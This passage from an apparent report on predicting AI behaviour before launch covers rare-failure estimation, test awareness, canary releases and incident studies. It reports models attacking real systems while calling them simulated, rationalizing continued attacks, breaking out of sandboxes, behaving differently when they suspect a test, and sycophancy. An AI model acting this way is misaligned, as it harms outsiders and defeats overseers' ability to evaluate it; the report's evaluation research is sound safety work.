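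Most of these probabilities were tiny because the researchers calculated the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 actual replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of 1.5.

One of their experiments comes closer to forecasting an untested configuration. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. For questions where no tested prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer, they forecast the highest probability that answer would reach with any of up to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. A developer could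 use this approach to estimate how badly a model might behave under the worst instructions its customers write. But a single model wrote all the prompts, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Small differences in wording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from less than one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A test written in one style could therefore badly underestimate the risk from users who write differently.

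Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the largest factor they tested was 900.

### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

An alternative to extending a trend is importance sampling, in which an evaluator makes a model fail more often and then corrects for the distortion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this method, on small models, with extrapolating from the models' internal activity. Importance sampling worked better, and both beat plain sampling.

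Angell and colleagues applied the idea to harmful replies. They made an unsafe copy of a model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, drew k replies from the copy, and weighted each one:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of producing reply xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the copy's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original's replies is harmful, and one in ten of the copy's. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them, each counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, and the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original would probably have found no harmful ones.

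This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the researchers checked it against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples were harmful. The comparison therefore provides little support for the method's smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They retrained a copy of the model to make an event more common, while limiting how far the copy drifted from the original. For simple events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is included. The largest model they used had only about 2.6 billion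 parameters.

Long agent runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the copy makes every token in a 1,000-token run 1% more likely than the original does, the run's weight is about 1/21,000, and if it makes every token 1% less likely, the weight is about 23,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

The copy may also learn only the easiest way to fail. Suppose an altered copy of the wholesaler's model often pays the wrong firm by confusing similar names, but almost never by trusting a forged invoice. The sample would contain many failures with steady weights, so the estimate would look reliable but would leave out most of the fraud. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights observed in a sample cannot show whether the sample has missed other routes to the same failure.

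An evaluator can avoid using an altered copy of the model by spending more effort on promising runs of the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a model partway through its replies and group the unfinished replies by signs of where they are heading. They continue more copies of replies in rare groups and fewer in common groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if one unfinished reply has a weight of 0.01, four copies of it get 0.0025 each. A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. To use this method on an agent, an evaluator would also have to copy the state of its tools at each pause, which is feasible in a mock workplace with a database but not on live systems.

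Parulekar and Liu compared several estimators on small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Some returned exactly zero for the rarest events because they never found an example, and another tended to overestimate. Three thousand runs of the original model without a failure at least put an upper bound on its failure rate, but a zero from an estimator that found no examples does not. An evaluator checking a payment tool might prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed failure.

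Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. They also can't supply a missing affordance. Williams and colleagues suggest weighted sampling to find rare failures in replayed conversations, but warn that it would not be enough if a new affordance causes failures that old conversations don't bring out.

### Trends along one setting

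Evaluators may also want to forecast behavior at context or run lengths longer than any they have tested. Sometimes the trend is regular. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a weakness in long-context models that grew as a power law with context length. But GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate, as described earlier, was higher with 200,000 tokens of filler than with none, then lower again at 800,000. Extrapolating linearly from the first two results would have given an impossible refusal rate of 145% at 800,000 tokens.

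For run length, the simplest forecast assumes that every step carries the same independent risk h:

chance of at least one failure in T steps = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If the wholesaler's model pays the wrong firm on one invoice in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong payment is about 1% in a night of 100 invoices and about 92% over 250 such nights.

Risk may instead rise during a run, as early mistakes affect later steps or old permissions go out of date. In OpenAI's tests of its always-on agents, the share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% with five intermediate tasks to 19.7% with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, the share with ten would have been between 14% and 17%, depending on whether the first and last tasks count. A forecast based on constant risk would therefore have been too low, though two measurements can't establish a trend.

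An evaluator can check a trend by holding back the largest setting they can test. For example, they could fit a curve to results from contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, forecast the rate at 128,000, and then measure it. If the forecast is wrong there, they have no reason to trust it at 256,000. A correct forecast supports extrapolating modestly further, but only if nothing else changes. However, many scaffolds summarize older text when the context is nearly full. After that, the model works from a summary that may leave out details such as a disputed invoice, and results from shorter runs don't show this problem.

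### What past behavior can prove

Even unlimited records of an agent's past behavior may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for an idealized agent that acts as if it had a model of cause and effect and always chooses the action this model rates best. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts what each action does in the environment where it was observed, a property they call grounding. The observers know the results of every available action there, including the score the agent tries to maximize, but can't see the agent's causal model.

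Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Observers know how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two causal models that fit the past data perfectly lead to opposite choices:

| Patients | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
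|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, as observed | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one causal model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because only 40% of ordinary patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment B worked for all of them and A for half, which adds 20 percentage points to B's overall success rate relative to A's. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that only A would work for them, which would put A ahead by 40 points overall, or that only B would, which would put B ahead by 80. Observers therefore can't rule out either choice.

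In this simple case, they can rule out treatment A only if:

B's lead in the cases already seen > share of cases never seen

B's lead and the share never seen are both measured as percentages of all patients. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, a 20-point lead for B would have exceeded the 10% never seen, so observers could have been sure that the AI would not choose A.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if observers know which part of the environment will change but not how, they can't rule out any action, however much they have seen. An evaluator is in a similar position when a feature is only a vague plan. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible choices, and data about the new environment can also narrow it. Weaker assumptions widen the range. When the researchers allowed the medical AI's predictions to be slightly wrong, B's possible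 advantage ran from −55 to +88 points instead of −40 to +80. If observers have no idea how the score they see relates to the agent's actual objective, they can't narrow down its possible choices at all.

These limits apply to what observers can prove, so a good guess may still be possible. The bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, including very strange ones, but a real medical AI has probably learned from textbooks that make some beliefs much more likely than others. Real language models may also choose inconsistently, in which case the proofs don't apply to them. For a planned feature, the proofs are one more reason to test the model in a mock version of the new environment instead of collecting more records from the old one.

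### When to extend a trend

Extrapolation is reasonable if the trend is smooth throughout the tested range, failures beyond it have the same cause, and the model gains no new actions. Suppose the wholesaler expects ten times as many invoices from the same kinds of supplier. The model will still confuse similar names and have the same payment tool, so multiplying the measured error rate by the new number of invoices should give a fair forecast of errors.

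Doubling the length of each overnight run is riskier. The evaluator should first read the failures from the longest runs tested so far. If the model still pays the wrong firm only because firms have similar names, the old trend may hold. If it has started losing track of which invoices it has paid, these failures have a different cause, and error rates from short runs are a poor guide to how quickly they will increase.

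Letting the model change suppliers' bank details gives it a new kind of action, and one forged email could then redirect every later payment to a supplier. The wholesaler has no past error rate for these changes, so it needs to test them directly, even if the model has handled payments well.

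## Whether behavior in a simulation carries over to the real setting

Suppose the wholesaler uses a mock to test how its model handles changes to suppliers' bank details. The result is useful only if the model would act the same way with real suppliers. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. It may also behave worse, if it thinks nothing around it is real and so nobody could get hurt. Outside a test, a model can also wrongly treat a real company as part of an exercise.

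### Whether a model can tell

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays of such conversations, and in traditional tests. The tests included math problems, coding tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. The researchers used three measures:

- **Detection:** a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the full record and judged whether it came from real use or a test.
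- **Stated awareness:** a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was evaluating it.
- **Metagaming:** another monitor searched for reasoning about how the model's work would be overseen.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

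On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

Detection measures what a model can work out when asked, while the other two measures cover what it wrote unprompted during the task. GPT-5.2 could recognize almost every test but said so in at most about a quarter of runs, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model was fooled.

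The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A 5% error rate on real conversations matters because real conversations far outnumber tests. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were tests, the detector would flag about 99 of them and 5,375 of the real conversations, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. If a model became careless whenever its surroundings looked like a test, most of the conversations it handled carelessly would be with real users.

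### A simulated AI lab

A model can recognize a test from its surroundings, such as an implausible tool reply, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured these two effects separately. They used Petri to build a simulation in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. To make it realistic, they studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and the way it manages context.

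To test the simulated surroundings alone, the researchers summarized tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulation. They then showed Claude models one real record and one simulated record and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The 62% may overstate how easily models can recognize the simulation. All the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work, so it may have noticed a difference in style.

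When the tasks involved opportunities for sabotage, every model identified the simulated records more easily. Without being asked, Sonnet 4.5 also raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included GPT-5. This is only modestly reassuring, because the models could often have recognized the test, and a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks, which left fewer chances to see what they would do after accepting.

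Petri's auditor can also retry when a model becomes suspicious, so counting suspicion only in the final attempt makes the simulation look more convincing than it was. Souly and colleagues therefore measured suspicion separately for the final attempt, for any attempt, and as an average over all attempts.

### Why an unbuilt feature is hard to disguise

The replays of ChatGPT conversations looked real because they began with real users' messages, but an unbuilt feature has no such messages. An evaluator can surround a mock payment tool with genuine invoices and emails, but the model may still take the task for a test because it is unusual for a chatbot. Souly and colleagues think this problem may be unavoidable, since many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

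They also explain why a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not ruin a test. If the real task will look as unusual as the simulated one, the model will be suspicious in both, and its behavior in the simulation can still represent its behavior in use. The wholesaler's model may wonder whether the bank account is real on the first night of real payments, just as it did in the simulation. The evaluator aims for the simulation and the launch to raise the same amount of suspicion, even if it isn't zero.

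Behavior in the simulation may not keep matching behavior in the real setting. Once the payment tool has customers and public documentation, a later model may have read about it in training and assume it is real. If the earlier model behaved well only because the tool looked like a trap, its test results would overstate how well the later model will behave.

### Rerunning incidents with edited evidence

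In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and some of them described those systems as simulated. Anthropic investigated whether these beliefs had affected the models' actions by resampling the transcripts:

1. Cut the transcript just before an important decision.
2. Edit what the model has seen, for example by adding a sign that a server is real.
3. Let the model continue for one or more turns, while another Claude model simulates the tools.
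4. Count how often it takes the harmful action, and compare this with reruns of the unedited transcript.

Everything before the edit stays the same, so a large difference in the counts is probably due to the edit. This is stronger evidence about causes than the model's own explanation.

The researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package. In reruns without edits, it acknowledged that its target might be real about 11% of the time. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate information, this rose to 88%, but the model still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when they added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place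 to upload the package.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had already recognized that the company it attacked was real, but assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise.

| What the researchers added | Reruns with any action against the company's system | Reruns with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
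| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the number of attempts to change data, scan the system or get around a login. Opus 4.7 responded strongly to evidence about permission, but an evaluator who varied only the realism of the test would have concluded that the model ignored evidence.

A third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack during the incident after recognizing that the company was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did when they made the company look fictitious.

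The research model also behaved differently when the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It always quit within four turns when they reran it from the point where it found that its target had gone down. When they started from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. A test of the payment tool could likewise include runs with and without a way for the model to report that it can't finish.

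The timing of a rule can also change the result. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. If the payment rules appear just before a suspicious invoice in the wholesaler's test, the result may overestimate how well the model will follow those rules hours into a night's work.

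Resampling doesn't show how often a fresh run would go wrong, because the model starts partway through a run that has already gone wrong and may continue the same behavior. Results also depend heavily on the transcript. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 in Mythos 5's transcript, it always declined to proceed, but it almost never declined in the research model's transcript.

### Sixteen corrections and an explicit ban

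AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that replaces older text when an agent's context fills up. They first removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 corrections, for example that the project's connection to the exercise was a coincidence and that the attack would affect real people.

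For each version, the researchers either asked the model about the attack or let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four corrections that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 corrections. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to those corrections reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

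These results fit Anthropic's. Circumstantial evidence changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, while an explicit statement usually changed its actions. The three remaining attacks are worrying, though a developer would normally put such a ban in the system prompt or a user's message. A model might give it more weight there than in a summary.

Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the project's maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

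Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also have such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction, so AISI thinks Mythos 5 was reasoning toward a conclusion that let it continue.

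Anthropic found a related pattern when it paused the transcript of Mythos 5's own incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility soon after it settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

### What simulated replications can predict

Both organizations built new exercises on a mock internet to see what models do from the start of a task. Anthropic's exercises had no permitted solution, and the company counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts, and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

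| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Both found Mythos 5 the worst, but the two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the difference comes from Anthropic's broader definition of harm. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out misbehavior, which probably raised its rates. The company does not know how often real use combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so none of these figures is a forecast for deployment.

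Rankings of models are somewhat more reliable than rates, but they can change with the scenario. In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sealed environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but it reports a higher rate, 70%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

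The replications also leave it unclear how the models would have acted if they had thought the setting was real. In every run where a Claude model did severe harm in Anthropic's exercise, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

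One could try to correct for this. If *u* is the share of runs in which a model treats its surroundings as fake, then:

overall rate = u × rate when it treats them as fake + (1 − u) × rate when it treats them as real

Suppose the wholesaler's model treats the mock as fake in 40% of runs. It pays a forged invoice in half of those runs and in 1% of the rest, so it pays in 20.6% of runs overall. If it mistook real work for a mock only 1% of the time, the rate in real use would be about 1.5%.

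This correction assumes that the model's belief drives its actions and that we know how often that belief is mistaken in real use. The resampling experiments cast doubt on the first assumption, because after the edits Mythos 5 acknowledged far more often that the setting was real but did not become more careful. If a model calls its surroundings fake because it has already decided to continue, it may do the same whenever it is similarly tempted during real work.

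On the second assumption, Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. That figure is an average over everyday work, but during its real incident, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated when taking 72% of its actions.

AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in one. The case for this is strong with Mythos 5, which wrote the same thing while attacking real people. It is weaker with GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated. Astra might act differently with real tools, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident.

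It is also uncertain whether good results carry over. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while newer Claude models considered it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

GPT-5.5's score of 0% also might not carry over to a configuration that removes practical obstacles to attacking. When it did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles, including the difficulty of carrying out the attack, whereas Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Evaluators who see no harmful behavior should read the model's reasoning before assuming that the result will carry over.

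### What internal measurements can add

A model's statements about its surroundings may be unreliable, so researchers have looked for evidence in its internal activity. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn that activity into written descriptions, and a tool that measures how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually precedes a given word.

Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the setting was real, although the nearby reasoning expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The other tool found slightly elevated signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in passages that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar passages.

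Both results suggest that Mythos 5 was less certain than it sounded, but the evidence is weak because autoencoders can produce false details and the difference in the word signals is small. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

Even an accurate description can be hard to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly included something like "building a justification for continuing". This could reflect a hidden motive or just the content of the answer, in which the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated.

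The research model provided a better comparison. Anthropic found signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. Ten answers are too few to support a strong conclusion.

A model's own statements may be unreliable, but Anthropic still trusts them more than internal measurements because researchers have more experience interpreting what models write. Internal measurements are more useful to evaluators for deciding which transcripts to examine than for confirming that a model believed a test was real.

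Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also test directly what causes its behavior. If weakening a signal linked to suspicion made the model behave worse in a mock, its earlier good behavior probably depended in part on recognizing the test. The wholesaler probably can't do this with a model it rents, but it can change the evidence the model sees. It could rerun the same suspicious request to change bank details with different notes, saying that the account is live, that it is a test account, or that the model has no authority to change the details. If the model refuses only when the account appears to be live, the mock has made it look more dangerous than it is. A clean result in the mock is weak evidence of what will happen after launch if the model refuses only when the account appears to be a test.

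## Feature flags, shadow runs and canary releases

Tests on a mock leave some doubt about how a model will act with real suppliers, and only the live product can settle it. Software teams have the same problem with ordinary code, because some bugs appear only in production. Google therefore assumes that every new release may contain one, according to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017). So teams try to limit how many people a fault can reach and how long it lasts, mainly by installing new code first and deciding separately when to switch it on.

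### Installing a feature without switching it on

At its simplest, a feature flag is a line in a program that checks a setting and runs either the new code or the old. Hodgson explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) that flags let teams install unfinished code on live systems without anyone using it. The program can check the flag separately for each request, so different people can get different features from the same installation. The wholesaler could install the payment tool in March, turn it on for its engineers in April, and use it for a random 1% of suppliers in May.

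Hodgson distinguishes flags by purpose. Release flags hide unfinished features and usually last a week or two. Experiment flags let teams compare two versions, and permission flags give certain customers extra features, sometimes for years. Operations flags let staff turn a feature off quickly when something goes wrong, and a few of these "kill switches" may stay in place indefinitely. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* recommends the same approach for phone apps, because switching off a faulty feature is much faster than updating every phone.

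Hodgson advises testing the settings planned for launch and the same settings with the new flags off, rather than every combination of flags. He adds that many teams also test with all flags on. He argues that most flags don't interact, but that is a riskier assumption for a language model, which reads all its instructions and tool descriptions together. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. An instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but it made the coding agent worse when combined with other prompt changes. Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

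### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the old and new systems both receive live inputs, but only the old one acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulator tests and before a canary release.

Shadow runs work well when a system makes one decision per input. The wholesaler's model could name a payee for each invoice while a clerk kept making the payments. After a month, the wholesaler could compare each of the model's choices with the clerk's without having risked any money.

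An agent, however, takes many steps, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the shadow agent decides to email a supplier to ask which of two branches sent an invoice. Nobody sends the email, so the supplier never replies. The evaluator has to either stop the run or invent a reply, and inventing one turns the shadow run into another mock.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded run stops predicting what another model would do. Two small Qwen models worked on programming tasks. Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it stood 30% or 70% of the way through each run, then let either the same model or the other one continue. The table shows the average share of the remaining recorded steps that the continuation matched before it took a different action.

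| Recorded model | Point of takeover | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70% | 86% | 39% |

After an early takeover, the other model's first action differed from the recording about three-quarters of the time. Some of these differences may not matter, because the comparison counted any change in a command's text as a difference. The models also solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, and stronger models might diverge less. But a shadow agent faces the same difficulty, because after its first different action, the live system's records describe a situation that the agent might never have reached.

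Developers of self-driving cars can score a driving system against recordings of another driver, or let its own choices steer the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between one score of each kind, so recordings can be a good guide to which system drives better. They are less reliable for approving an update. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), 6 of 12 updates to one driving system passed a release rule based on errors against recordings, although all 12 scored below the original when the system steered. Only three of the updates that passed this rule or a similar one were detectably worse, so chance may explain some of the drops.

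Alternatively, the agent can propose each action and a clerk can carry it out if it looks right. The agent then sees real consequences, although the clerk's refusals also change the run. In a true shadow run, engineers have to make sure the agent's calls can't reach the bank. Google's *Canarying Releases* similarly warns that sending artificial traffic to a billing system might charge real customers.

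### Canary releases and automatic rollback

In a canary release, a small share of users or traffic gets the new version while the rest stays on the old one as a control. If the canary does much worse than the control, the team stops the release and returns everyone to the old version. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated much of this process with a service that compares the two groups. Depending on the result, the release can continue or be rolled back, or a person can be alerted.

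Suppose a canary release gets 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which limits the damage but makes the fault hard to see. Google therefore recommends measuring the canary and the control separately, using no more than about a dozen metrics. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back on signs such as data-leak alerts or an unusual pattern of tool calls.

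Canaries seem to prevent many ordinary failures. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). But a gradual release can test only the conditions that occur during it. In May 2025, Google installed new code region by region in the system that checks requests to its cloud services. The code had a fault that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger, and no such change occurred during the rollout. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds on June 12 and crashed the system worldwide. Google had an off switch, but it took 40 minutes to put into effect.

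Google had released the code in stages but had not done the same with the policy data that the code read. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model gradually and then changing its instructions for every user at once.

### Knight Capital

The best-known failure involving a feature flag cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

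The old code, known as Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new stock exchange program. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

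When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, because the old code was still there.

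Much like an unseen model behavior, Power Peg lay dormant in the live system until a configuration change triggered it. Its nine years without trouble were therefore no evidence that it was safe. A change elsewhere in the program had also altered what the old code would do, much as updating a model can change how it would use a tool that is still switched off.

However, engineers could have found Power Peg by reading the program and then deleted it, which they can't do with a tendency spread across a model's weights. Power Peg also failed reliably once activated, so one well-designed test order would probably have exposed it, whereas a model might pay the wrong supplier only once in thousands of invoices.

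The failed repair also matters for AI products, because rolling back is safe only if the earlier version is still safe. If a new agent has written misleading notes into a shared memory file, switching back to the old agent leaves those notes in place, and the old agent may act on them. A firm limit on total exposure can help when nobody understands the fault. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The wholesaler's €500 limit on each payment has a similar weakness, because the model could still make a thousand payments.

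### How long a canary has to run

A canary can expose a rare failure only if it covers enough sessions and someone notices the failure. The earlier calculation for n independent runs with failure probability p therefore needs one more term, d, the share of failures that a monitor catches:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of 20,000 sessions and the canary gets 20,000 sessions a day:

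| Days | Monitor catches every failure | Monitor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

A monitor that catches half the failures needs twice as long to reach 95%. If it catches none, no canary is long enough. If the canary receives 1% of all traffic and produces one failure a day, a full launch would produce about 100 a day.

One failure may be enough to stop a release if it is serious and the old version never fails that way. If the old version also fails that way, the team has to judge whether the new one is worse. Suppose the old failure rate is 1 in 20,000 and the new version doubles it. Over ten days, the canary should produce about 20 failures instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would catch the doubling about 84% of the time, and would stop a version whose failure rate had not changed about 5% of the time.

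Sessions are also less independent than the formula assumes, because a canary usually gives the new version to the same customers every time. If a fault affects only 50 customers, a random 1% of customers has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Choosing a new group of customers improves that chance, but running the canary longer on the same group doesn't.

A small company may never collect enough sessions. If the wholesaler processes 100 invoices a night and gives the new model 5% of them, the canary will take 11 years to reach 20,000. The canary could reveal common problems, but the wholesaler would have to look for rare ones in a mock or rely on tests by the model's developer.

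### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, even though the company had tried the update on users first. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experts talk to the model, and gave a small number of users access. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite the good results elsewhere, and it chose to launch.

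None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, whereas sycophancy can harm someone using the product as intended.

The user trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These measures could easily favor a sycophantic model, since people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which it thinks helped make the model more sycophantic. The trial therefore partly measured whether the model had become better at getting the user approval it was trained for. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the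 wrong decision.

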